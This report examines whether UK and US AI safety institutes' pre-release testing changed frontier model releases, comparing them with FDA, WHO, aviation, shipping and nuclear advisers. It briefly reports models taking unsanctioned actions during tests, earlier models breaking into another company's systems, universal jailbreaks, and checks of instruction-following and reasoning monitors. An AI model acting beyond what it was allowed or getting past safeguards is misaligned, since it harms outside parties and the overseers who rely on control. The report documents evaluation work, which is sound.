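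Preparing a test takes much longer than running it, but preparation can be quick when the scenario comes from a real incident. On 4 August AISI said it had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its July tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI drew on cases of this kind to test whether Astra would attack outside targets, and it had results before the launch on 3 September.

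### What followed from the tests

A finding can lead to a repaired safeguard, a change in the terms of release or a delay. The table lists these outcomes separately because the evidence for them is very uneven. "None public" means no public evidence links the outcome to the institute's test.

| Test | Safeguard repaired | Terms of release changed | Release delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | None public | None public | None public |
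| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes, according to OpenAI | None public | No; CAISI attacked the released product |
| Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic | None public | None public |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None public | Limited access, but no sign that AISI caused it | None public |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None public | Phased access, based on OpenAI's own assessment | None public |
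| Zero Energy, December 2026 | None public | None public | No; both models were already out |

The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They published their report on Sonnet on 19 November 2024, about four weeks after its launch, and their report on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its launch. The tests showed that two governments could examine an American company's model together before the public had it. Neither test is publicly known to have changed the model or its launch.

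### Repairs in 2025

There is better evidence of practical results from 2025. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, to learn how the system worked. It later attacked the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

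CAISI initially thought attackers could not exploit these flaws, because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. Its team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first judgement, OpenAI might have given the flaws a much lower priority.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) presents this work as an example of testing that produced "real-world security improvements". The finding is credible because OpenAI had little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product. It had more reason to present the repair favourably, and no outside party is known to have checked the repair. The case also shows that early access can be useful after launch, since CAISI's knowledge of the system helped it attack the finished product.

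AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its engineering, policies or classifiers. OpenAI also measured improvements in its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, and set up special test configurations for the institute. This is the clearest public example of a foreign institute contributing to fixes at OpenAI, but the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

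In September 2025, Anthropic gave a similar account of its work with the two institutes. It said that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking the particular technique. This account, too, relies on the developer's word.

The UK government (2025) made a broader claim in December, saying that AISI was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the publicly documented repairs concern only a few of them. Confidential repairs could explain much of the gap, because neither AISI nor the developer has a strong reason to describe a flaw that the developer has quietly fixed.

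### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Completing the attack requires 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports a 73% success rate on separate expert-level security challenges. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks differed from real ones and might be easier to attack. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them.

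AISI published these results six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had already limited access to selected partners. AISI may have shared its results before the announcement, but there is no public evidence that the results affected the restriction. They were more clearly useful as an independent check on the company's dramatic claims about its own product.

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 slightly outperformed Mythos Preview on the individual expert tasks in a set of 95 security challenges at several difficulty levels. AISI's main point was that these capabilities came from general progress in AI, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also explains. In May, AISI added that recent models had exceeded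 its earlier trend for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone.

Comparing a new model's capabilities with those of other developers' models is very useful for release decisions. If another model can already do the same thing, restricting the new one gives defenders less protection than it seems to. Anthropic made this argument in the Fable 5 dispute. An institute that tests several companies' models is less likely to be suspected of self-interest when it makes the comparison.

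### GPT-6 Astra's terms of release

OpenAI restricted parts of Astra's release because of the model's cyber capabilities, but its public explanation relies on its own work. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its internal framework. Its experts then gave Astra several long tasks against widely used software without guiding the model's research. The model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

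The company required stronger protection against misuse and against unauthorised action by the model. It first opened a special access programme for cyber defenders to a limited set of organisations and planned to expand it in phases. It also applied stricter model rules to accounts it considered risky. Irregular, a private security laboratory, provided further evidence of a large increase in capability. In Irregular's test of finding and exploiting flaws in real products, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges classed as "Elite".

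The system card does not attribute any of these restrictions, or any particular repair, to AISI. The safeguard repairs it describes in most detail followed OpenAI's own automated attacks. AISI's published findings were about whether Astra would stay within its instructions and whether monitors could follow its reasoning. OpenAI may have acted on these findings without saying so, but the public evidence suggests that they did more to inform readers of the system card than to change the release.

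The findings do not appear to have delayed the launch either. OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra in the preceding weeks until it met new security requirements. The company attributed those requirements to Astra's possible Critical rating and to the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models broke into another company's systems.

### The Zero Energy results

In 2026, two OpenAI models autonomously compromised Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, but the result came too late to inform the release of either model. AISI spent five months building the network. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that AISI designed it with the NCSC and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a route to the target. The models had to obtain a credential for an administrator's account.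 AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cybersecurity simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

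Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no human security team. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside a network, but give little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

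AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because both models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI plans to test other companies' models too. The setup error makes the test's difficulty hard to compare with that of earlier tests, but the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is convincing.

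When AISI published the results on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for about two weeks. AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have received some results before launch, but whether it did is not publicly known. The Zero Energy results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, but OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra that rating before releasing it.

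The results affected advice to potential victims sooner. The NCSC warned that models of this kind could compromise some British companies' networks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. British organisations could follow that advice without waiting for OpenAI or the US government to act.

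## Judging whether the advice changed a decision

The simplest way to judge an adviser is to calculate the agreement rate, the share of its recommendations that match the final decision. This rate is easy to misread because the decision-maker may have intended to do the same thing anyway. It cannot show influence, which is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the advice.

### A worked example

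Suppose an institute makes 20 recommendations about frontier models and the authority follows 16 of them, an agreement rate of 80%. But the authority wrote down its plans before each recommendation arrived, and 13 of the recommendations matched what it already intended to do.

| | Followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched the plan | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Recommendation departed from the plan | 3 | 4 | 7 |
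| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Only the seven recommendations that departed from the plan would have required the authority to change its decision. It followed three of them, so the relevant rate is 3/7, or 43%.

This figure could still be too high, because new evidence or pressure from another government, rather than the advice, could have changed the three plans. It could also be too low, because advice that matches a plan may stop the authority from abandoning it when a company objects, and an institute that talks to officials early may shape the plan before anyone writes it down. Seven cases are also very few. If they are a random sample of how the authority behaves, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates compatible with the data) runs from about 16% to 75%.

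An adviser can also look more influential than it is by asking for less. Suppose the institute foresees the four refusals and softens those recommendations until they match the authority's plans. The authority now follows all 20 recommendations, so the agreement rate rises to 100%. The informative figure also rises to 100%, because the authority follows all three recommendations that still depart from its plans. But the institute has changed only the same three decisions as before, and the record no longer includes its four warnings.

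An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to soften its advice. An evaluator can detect this only by comparing the institute's first findings with the advice it finally sent. Softening can still be sensible. If the institute expects the authority to refuse a withdrawal, asks for a two-week delay instead, and gets it, the advice has changed the decision. The evaluator should record this as a delay, not as full acceptance of the original concern.

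### Which evidence to trust

Several kinds of evidence can help to separate influence from agreement. They are listed here from strongest to weakest.

1. **A dated plan compared with the final decision.** A plan written before the advice arrived shows what the decision-maker intended. The American executive order on frontier models is a partial example, because an earlier draft reportedly asked for a much longer period of government access. If the reports are right, officials changed their minds, but the two texts do not show who persuaded them.
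2. **A written response to the advice.** A reply that describes a change and gives the advice as the reason connects the two directly. But a reply can also be a refusal. In November 2020, no member of an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted to approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA approved it the next year and published a short response to some of the committee's points, according to Daval and Kesselheim (2023), in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* adds that the agency's reviewers had disputed the panel's conclusions at length. The FDA had clearly read the advice, and it rejected it.
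3. **Repairs confirmed by retest.** If an institute reports a flaw, tests again and finds it gone, the product has changed in the way the institute wanted. The developer may have found the same flaw itself, so the date of the report matters. A repair also reveals little about whether anyone considered delaying the release.
4. **Citation in the decision.** Decision-makers have a reason to cite advice that supports them. The FDA uses favourable committee votes in public statements to bolster its credibility, as Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, point out.
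5. **Statements by participants.** People who took part may know why a decision changed, but they may also want to flatter the adviser or themselves. An admission of failure is more believable. On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman, told a government committee that the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend travel restrictions against COVID-19. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China, as he told Eaton and Humphreys (2020), in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*.

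Most of the public evidence that foreign testing has improved AI models comes from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, which makes it the weakest kind. AISI could make the companies' accounts much more convincing by publishing the dates of its reports and the results of its retests.

### How often the FDA departs from its committees

Outside experts on the FDA's committees usually vote on a specific question, such as whether the agency should approve a drug, but their votes do not bind the agency. Because most votes and final decisions are public, researchers can calculate how often the two agree across hundreds of cases.

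*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA acted against the advice in 22% of cases, and three-quarters of those decisions were more restrictive than the committee wanted. It was more likely to depart from the advice when committee members were divided. Media coverage of a meeting had no measurable association with whether the FDA followed the advice.

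Safety measures for products already on sale were an exception to this caution. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA departed from the advice given at 13 of the 27 meetings on such measures. In 12 of those cases, it did less than the committee had recommended.

Daval and colleagues covered 409 meetings of the drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They took each majority vote from the minutes and traced the FDA's later action through drug labels, databases and press releases. By November 2022, the agency's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare. The table adds two further counts, one from *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* and one by the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

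| Source | Period | Cases | FDA action matched the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | 88% |
| *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members* | 2017–2021 | 88 | 85% |
| Jefferies, in BioSpace | 2020–2024 | About 53 | 84% |
| Jefferies, in BioSpace | 2025 | 7 | 57% |

Some of the variation comes from when the researchers stopped counting. One year after votes on new drugs, the FDA had approved 85% of those with a positive vote and held back 88% of those with a negative vote. By November 2022, the figures were 97% and 67%. Drugs approved after a negative vote had waited a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. New evidence may have emerged during that time, so a late approval does not always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. Decisions about AI releases can be settled within weeks,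 so an evaluator should set a short follow-up period in advance.

None of these percentages measures influence, because the committees may have persuaded the FDA or simply predicted what it would do. Daval and colleagues also suggest that the agency may organise meetings to favour the outcome it wants. Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, looked for better evidence of influence in data from 1997 to 2006. They found that drugs with a larger share of votes in favour were more likely to be approved and were approved faster. But a drug with strong trial results would tend to win more votes and a quicker approval even if the FDA ignored the committee.

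FDA staff traditionally present their own analysis at these meetings, so a better test would treat that analysis as the plan and look only at the votes that went against it. Daval and colleagues compared the votes only with the final action, so their 88% corresponds to the 80% in the worked example, not the 43%.

In 2025, the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases. This is also 43%, but here it is the share of advice that the agency rejected. If the previous rate of 16% still applied, the FDA would go against its advisers in three or more of seven cases about 9% of the time by chance. The result suggests that the rate has risen, but seven decisions are too few to establish this.

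The evidence that the FDA asks for advice less often is much stronger. Meetings of the drug committees fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The whole agency held 14 committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). Jefferies probably arrived at seven by counting only meetings about particular drugs. One company, Sydnexis, said the FDA told it in July 2025 to prepare for a September meeting, cancelled it in August and rejected the company's drug in October. An agreement rate doesn't measure this loss of influence, because it includes only cases where the committee gave advice.

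High agreement is also worth little if the advice is poor. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used transcripts of meetings from 2007 to 2020 to model how 15 committees reached their recommendations. It estimated that seven committees had a better than 80% chance of recommending correctly, while four had a chance below 50%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a reason to judge the quality of advice separately from its influence.

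The FDA's committees have several advantages over a foreign institute that tests an AI model. They are domestic, and the FDA appoints the members, as GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains. The agency also chooses the question, and the committee answers it with a vote. A foreign institute often sends a technical finding without a recommendation, and the recipient may be a company that never asked for its opinion on the release. An institute with a lower agreement rate than the FDA's committees is therefore not necessarily a worse adviser.

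### How governments treated WHO's travel advice

WHO's position is closer to that of a foreign AI institute, because it advises governments from outside and cannot compel them. During the 2013–2016 West African Ebola outbreak, it declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014 and advised against general travel bans.

*Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) examined how states treated foreigners arriving from the worst-affected countries. In March and April 2015, Rhymer and Speare searched government, travel and news websites, and wrote to embassies when the answer was unclear. Of the 187 states with usable information, 58 (31%) exceeded or disregarded WHO's recommendations. Of those 58, 43 refused entry, including Australia and Canada, and most of the others required quarantine or a medical certificate.

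More states may have departed from the advice at some point than the study counted, because some had relaxed their rules by the time of the search. The other 69% had policies that matched the advice, but this doesn't show that the advice changed their decisions. Many of those governments may never have considered a ban, and the study did not look for their earlier plans.

Far more governments restricted travel during COVID-19. For *The adoption of international travel measures* (2024), Grépin, Song and colleagues compiled 11,431 measures from the first year of the pandemic. When WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and again did not recommend travel restrictions, more than 60% of its 194 member states had already adopted some travel measure. By 18 March, every member state had done so.

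These totals overstate how many governments defied WHO. They include health screening, such as temperature checks, which does not usually interfere much with travel. WHO also softened its position in late February, when it accepted that stronger measures might be justified in some circumstances at the start of an outbreak. Full border closures are a clearer sign that a government departed from the advice, and about 56% of member states had imposed one by the end of 2020. Governments that acted before 30 January could not have been responding to that day's advice, just as a decision to launch a model cannot be a response to an institute's findings that arrive after the launch.

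WHO seems to have affected what governments did, though not in the direction it recommended. After it described the outbreak as a pandemic in March, governments adopted more restrictive measures. Grépin and colleagues cite earlier research that found a link between the announcement and the timing of travel measures, even after accounting for media attention and reported cases. Similarly, an AI institute could publish an alarming test result, and a government could then restrict the model more severely than the institute thought necessary.

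Foreign advice on an AI model is only partly comparable to WHO's travel advice. WHO gives the same advice to nearly 200 governments under a treaty, so researchers can compare many responses, but for an AI model there may be only one company or authority to persuade. The decision-maker can also be under the opposite pressure: WHO was asking frightened governments to restrict less, while an AI institute with a serious finding usually asks for more caution from a developer that wants to launch. The 31% from the Ebola study shows that official advice can fail often, but these differences make it a poor basis for predicting how often advice on AI will fail.

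### What can be measured for AI now

Outsiders can count how often an institute gets access to models before release, check whether its findings appear in the developer's launch documents, and record the fixes that developers credit to it. They should also count the models the institute could not access before release, such as Mythos 5.1, because a loss of access can matter as much as the FDA's cancelled meetings. In the EU, a qualified alert must be answered within two weeks, so outsiders will be able to measure response times if the Commission publishes the dates.

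Even a simple agreement rate cannot be calculated, because nobody has published exactly how many vulnerability reports AISI has sent OpenAI, how many of them led to changes, or which repairs OpenAI had already planned. Many findings also contain no recommendation for a final decision to match or contradict.

The missing data are mostly in documents that the institutes, companies and governments keep private:

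- AISI's reports to developers, together with the list of models it can test
- developers' internal release plans and the recommendations of their safety staff
- the US institute's recent findings
- the US government's voluntary framework for testing models, still unpublished in September 2026, and the classified threshold that goes with it
- the terms of the agreements between institutes and companies.

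Security justifies some of this secrecy, but the date of a report and the fact that the developer answered it seem to need less protection than the report's contents.

The most important missing documents are the release plans. With AISI's reports alone, a researcher could calculate an agreement rate but would not know which recommendations went beyond what the developer already planned to do.

### What a public register would have to contain

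The US government already keeps a database of its advisory committees. Canen and Iaryczower use it to report that the FDA fully followed 84% of its committees' recommendations and partly followed another 10%. The category for partial acceptance is worth copying, since a developer may delay a launch for less time than an institute recommended. But these percentages only measure how often the FDA's decisions matched the advice. To measure whether advice changed a decision, a register for AI would need the entries below.

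| Entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Model version, type of decision and name of the decision-maker | Advice on an early version may not apply to the released one |
| Who asked for the advice, and any request for access that the developer or a government refused | An adviser can lose influence by being left out |
| The decision-maker's plan, dated before the advice | Separates influence from agreement |
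| The first findings and the final advice, with dates | Reveals softening and late delivery |
| The level of access and any unfinished tests | Helps readers judge the quality of the advice |
| The written response: accepted, partly accepted or rejected, with reasons | Connects the advice to a change, or explains why there was none |
| The final decision, and other evidence that arrived before it | Allows for other causes |
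| The result of any retest | Confirms that a repair worked |

The plan would be the hardest entry to obtain. A developer won't want competitors to know its launch date, and a government may not want to reveal that it is considering a restriction. Either could deposit a sealed copy with the register before the advice arrives and agree to open it after the decision. Decision-makers could still write a vague plan, or one that makes them look more open to advice than they are. A standard form with specific questions about the launch date, intended users and safeguards would help.

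Neither the adviser nor the decision-maker should run the register alone, because both have an interest in how the record looks. An auditor with security clearance could check the confidential entries and publish totals for them. The register would still contain few cases for years, because probably only some of an institute's tests lead to advice that differs from a developer's plan. Until there are more cases, readers would learn more from individual entries than from percentages.

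## How advisory roles grew or stalled in other fields

The British and American institutes first tested unreleased frontier models together in 2024, so the AI record is too short to show whether advisers gain influence over time. Other fields have longer records. In aviation and shipping, international bodies that began by inspecting member states that volunteered now inspect nearly all of them. In nuclear power, governments considered and rejected a similar change after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

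| Field | Starting role | What prompted a change | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits | Voluntary assessments from 1995 | A crash in 1990, American checks on foreign authorities, and poor results in the first assessments | Assembly resolution; compulsory from 1999 | 187 of 193 states audited by 2024 |
| Shipping audits | Voluntary scheme adopted in 2005 | A UN request for binding measures | Treaty amendments; compulsory from 2016 | 168 states audited by July 2026 |
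| Nuclear reviews worldwide | Reviews on invitation | Fukushima | Action plan of 2011, with no binding duty | Reviews remain voluntary |
| Nuclear reviews in the EU | A review of each national regulator every ten years, from 2009 | Fukushima | Directive of 2014 | Two rounds of reviews on specific topics |
| Food standards | Optional standards from 1963 | Trade negotiations | Trade agreement of 1995 | Standards count in trade disputes |
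| Medicines | Foreign regulators join EU assessments from 2020 | COVID-19 | Confidentiality arrangements | Wider use, but still no vote |
| Reactor designs | Joint reviews from 2006 | Several countries considering the same designs | Cooperation between regulators | Shared findings, separate licences |

These cases can show what happened shortly before an adviser's position changed, but not how often advisory bodies gain power, because bodies that faded away attract less study.

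### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency founded in 1944, sets safety standards that national authorities apply. For its first fifty years it did not audit how well they did so, and the United States began checking before ICAO did. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner, Avianca Flight 52, crashed on Long Island, and Congress held hearings. *Aviation safety implementation and oversight* (Klang, 2020) lists the crash, the hearings, the American checks and ICAO's audits in that order. Klang is a lawyer for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which may have an interest in presenting its own programme as the model, but the dates support his account.

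The FAA checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. It visited 12 countries during a trial and published its policy in August 1992. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2018), a set of FAA slides, explains that the US government requires this safety finding when it considers whether a foreign airline may fly to the United States or share flight codes with an American one. Airlines could therefore lose access to the American market if their government neglected ICAO's standards, even though ICAO itself could not punish that government.

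ICAO's own programme started in 1995, after some states complained that ICAO could not ensure all members met their duties. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* reports that inspectors visited only states that volunteered, voluntary contributions paid for the work, and only the assessed state saw its results. The 67 assessments of the first two years nevertheless revealed weak supervision around the world. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits that would apply the same criteria to every state.

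ICAO's Assembly approved the audits on 2 October 1998, and they began on 1 January 1999. Every state had to sign the same memorandum without changing it. Warwick wrote that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, but the term applies only loosely. ICAO could now inspect every member, but it still could not fine a government or ground an airline. FlightGlobal reported at the time that members also agreed that nobody should use the audits for commercial gain.

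The pressure grew as more people could see the audit results. From 1999 all member states could read a summary of each audit, and later the full report. At a conference in Montreal in 2006, six African states, Panama and Cuba opposed publishing the results because they feared for their airlines and tourism. ICAO's Assad Kotaite then offered every state two years to improve before publication. Within half an hour, governments that had opposed publication supported it. Many asked for help improving, and the World Bank and the European Commission replied that only states that agreed to disclosure would get it, according to FlightGlobal.

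ICAO scores each state by the share of applicable audit questions on which it finds the state's arrangements satisfactory. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* shows that the average score across 159 states rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. The score for staff qualifications and training improved by almost 15 points, but the score for resolving known safety problems rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, it found 50 cases of improvement and 39 of decline. Progress under compulsory audits has therefore been slow and uneven, and governments have found it easier to set requirements than to fix the problems that inspectors find.

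Fatal accidents have also fallen since 1999, to well below what ICAO had projected from the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. Comparing accidents with that projection does not separate the effect of the audits from that of better technology, and ICAO credits several causes.

The audits examine whether a government can supervise aviation, but give ICAO no part in decisions about particular aircraft or airlines. Even in this case, the strongest of the seven, governments accepted a duty to admit ICAO's auditors but kept the decisions for themselves.

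### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, made the same change more slowly. IMO's *Historic background* traces the audits to a UN commission on sustainable development and names no accident as the cause. The commission invited IMO to develop binding measures so that ships of every flag would meet international rules. Governments instead began with a voluntary scheme, approving the idea in 2003 and adopting the procedures in November 2005. IMO audited 67 member states under the scheme between September 2006 and December 2015.

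Member states decided on compulsory audits long before the voluntary ones ended. In July 2009, less than three years after the first audit, IMO's Council agreed to phase in compulsory audits. The Assembly endorsed the plan that November and chose to carry it out by amending eight existing treaties and protocols, on subjects such as safety at sea, pollution and crew training. Governments therefore did not have to negotiate a separate treaty on audits. The audits became compulsory in January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*.

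The first round of compulsory audits took ten years. In July 2026, IMO announced that it had audited 168 states, or 94% of its members (IMO, 2026). A second round begins in July 2027, and IMO plans to monitor states continuously and choose audits based on risk. The 94% coverage shows that governments accept inspection, but a researcher would have to compare the audit results with later accidents or port detentions to find out whether ships became safer.

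### One nuclear accident, two outcomes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had sent foreign experts to review nuclear plants since the early 1980s, but only at a government's invitation. An IAEA record of a ministerial conference in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, includes a suggestion to consider making the reviews mandatory for all countries with nuclear power plants and publishing the results.

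The agency's staff then drafted an action plan, which became weaker with each version. They first dropped a target of reviewing 10% of the world's roughly 440 reactors, chosen at random, within three years. The next draft had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews". By 29 August the text only "strongly encouraged" countries to host them voluntarily, according to *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, a Reuters story carried by Eco-Business. Diplomats told Reuters that the United States, China, India and Pakistan were among the countries that wanted to keep national authorities in charge. France was among those that wanted stricter international action.

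The IAEA's board adopted its nuclear safety plan by consensus in September 2011. Canada told the board that others would see it as "a timid response by the Agency", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011). Switzerland called it a considerable step backwards, and diplomats mainly blamed American pressure, according to Energy Daily. The final text kept the voluntary wording and allowed the agency to publish a review only if the country concerned agreed. The diplomats spoke anonymously, so it is uncertain how much American pressure was to blame, but the drafts clearly show that the plan was weakened. One of the diplomats, speaking less than six months after the Fukushima accident, said people were less willing to act as thoughts of it faded.

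The EU responded to the same accident with a binding law, the Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014). Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, links the stronger rules to the tests of nuclear plants that European leaders ordered after Fukushima. Since 2009, EU law had required member states to invite an international review of their nuclear regulator at least every ten years. The directive added reviews of one safety topic at least every six years. For these reviews, each country assesses its own installations, invites all the other member states to examine the assessment, follows up the relevant findings and publishes the main results. After a serious accident, it must invite an international review without undue delay.

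Nineteen countries took part in the first of these reviews, on ageing reactors, and answered more than 2,300 questions from experts and the public. Twenty-two joined the second, on fire protection, which ended in 2025 and identified 54 areas for improvement in individual countries. *Topical Peer Reviews*, a page by ENSREG, the group of European regulators that leads the process, states that countries are working on them. The number of findings shows that the reviewers looked hard, but how many of them countries fix would be a better measure of the reviews' influence.

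Voting rules explain part of the difference. EU governments can pass a nuclear safety directive by a weighted majority, and the Commission can sue a country that ignores the directive. The IAEA's board wanted a text that everyone could accept, so the countries that objected to inspection had much more power over the wording.

### Food standards

The UN's food and health agencies created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards, such as limits on how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. For three decades, a standard had force in a country only if its government accepted it.

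Codex standards gained legal weight through a treaty that Codex did not write. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health took effect on 1 January 1995. It requires governments to base their rules on international standards where these exist, and for food safety those are the Codex standards. A rule that conforms to a Codex standard counts as compatible with the agreement, while a stricter rule needs a scientific justification. The change came about because exporting countries wanted to stop others from using health rules as hidden trade barriers.

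The first big test came in July 1995, when Codex adopted limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, although the EU banned beef from cattle treated with them. The United States and Canada challenged the ban. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled that the EU did not have to copy the Codex standard but that it lacked an adequate risk assessment for its stricter rule. The EU kept the ban anyway, and the United States won the right to impose retaliatory tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year. The legal weight of Codex's advice made it expensive to ignore but did not settle the EU's decision.

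The new status also made Codex more political. In 2012 its members approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Before 1995 a government could decline to accept a standard it disliked, but afterwards it had a reason to fight the standard in the committee. AI institutes that want their test methods to become law could expect the same quarrels, which might slow technical work that currently proceeds by agreement.

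### Advisers who joined the decision

Foreign regulators have a more modest role at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), but they are much more closely involved in individual decisions. In December 2020 the agency opened its reviews of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments to authorities from Australia, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, and to the World Health Organization. Through this scheme, called OPEN, their experts see the company's data under confidentiality arrangements and take part in the scientific discussions. They have no vote on the EMA's opinion, and each authority makes its own decision. The EMA has since extended OPEN to other medicines.

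OPEN lets foreign experts raise concerns before the committee forms its opinion, a stage that foreign AI institutes often miss. This early involvement also makes OPEN's influence hard to measure, because when experts from several authorities discuss the same file, the final opinion may not show who changed whose mind.

Nuclear regulators have worked together in a similar way since 2006, through a programme that lets them compare their reviews of the same new reactor design while each still issues its own licences. Finland, France and the UK were all examining the EPR, a large French reactor, when their regulators said in a joint statement in November 2009 that its control and safety systems were too closely connected, so one fault might disable both. All three asked for changes. The British and Finnish versions later gained a backup system that does not depend on software.

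This is good evidence that the regulators influenced the product, since their public, dated objection preceded the change. It is weaker evidence that foreign advice made the difference, because each regulator could have insisted on the change alone. The joint statement made it harder for the manufacturer to treat the objection as one country's peculiar demand. The regulators also had equal standing because each could withhold a licence, which a foreign AI institute joining a similar statement usually could not do.

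### What scholars say about growing authority

International lawyers call rules without binding force "soft law". The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that governments often choose soft law deliberately, because they give up less sovereignty and can learn before they commit themselves. Soft law can lead to binding law later. Shipping follows this pattern closely, and aviation follows it faster. But the IAEA's plant reviews were almost thirty years old when governments declined to make them compulsory, so time and experience are not enough. Food standards did become harder law, but through a trade negotiation, with little sign of the gradual learning that Abbott and Snidal describe.

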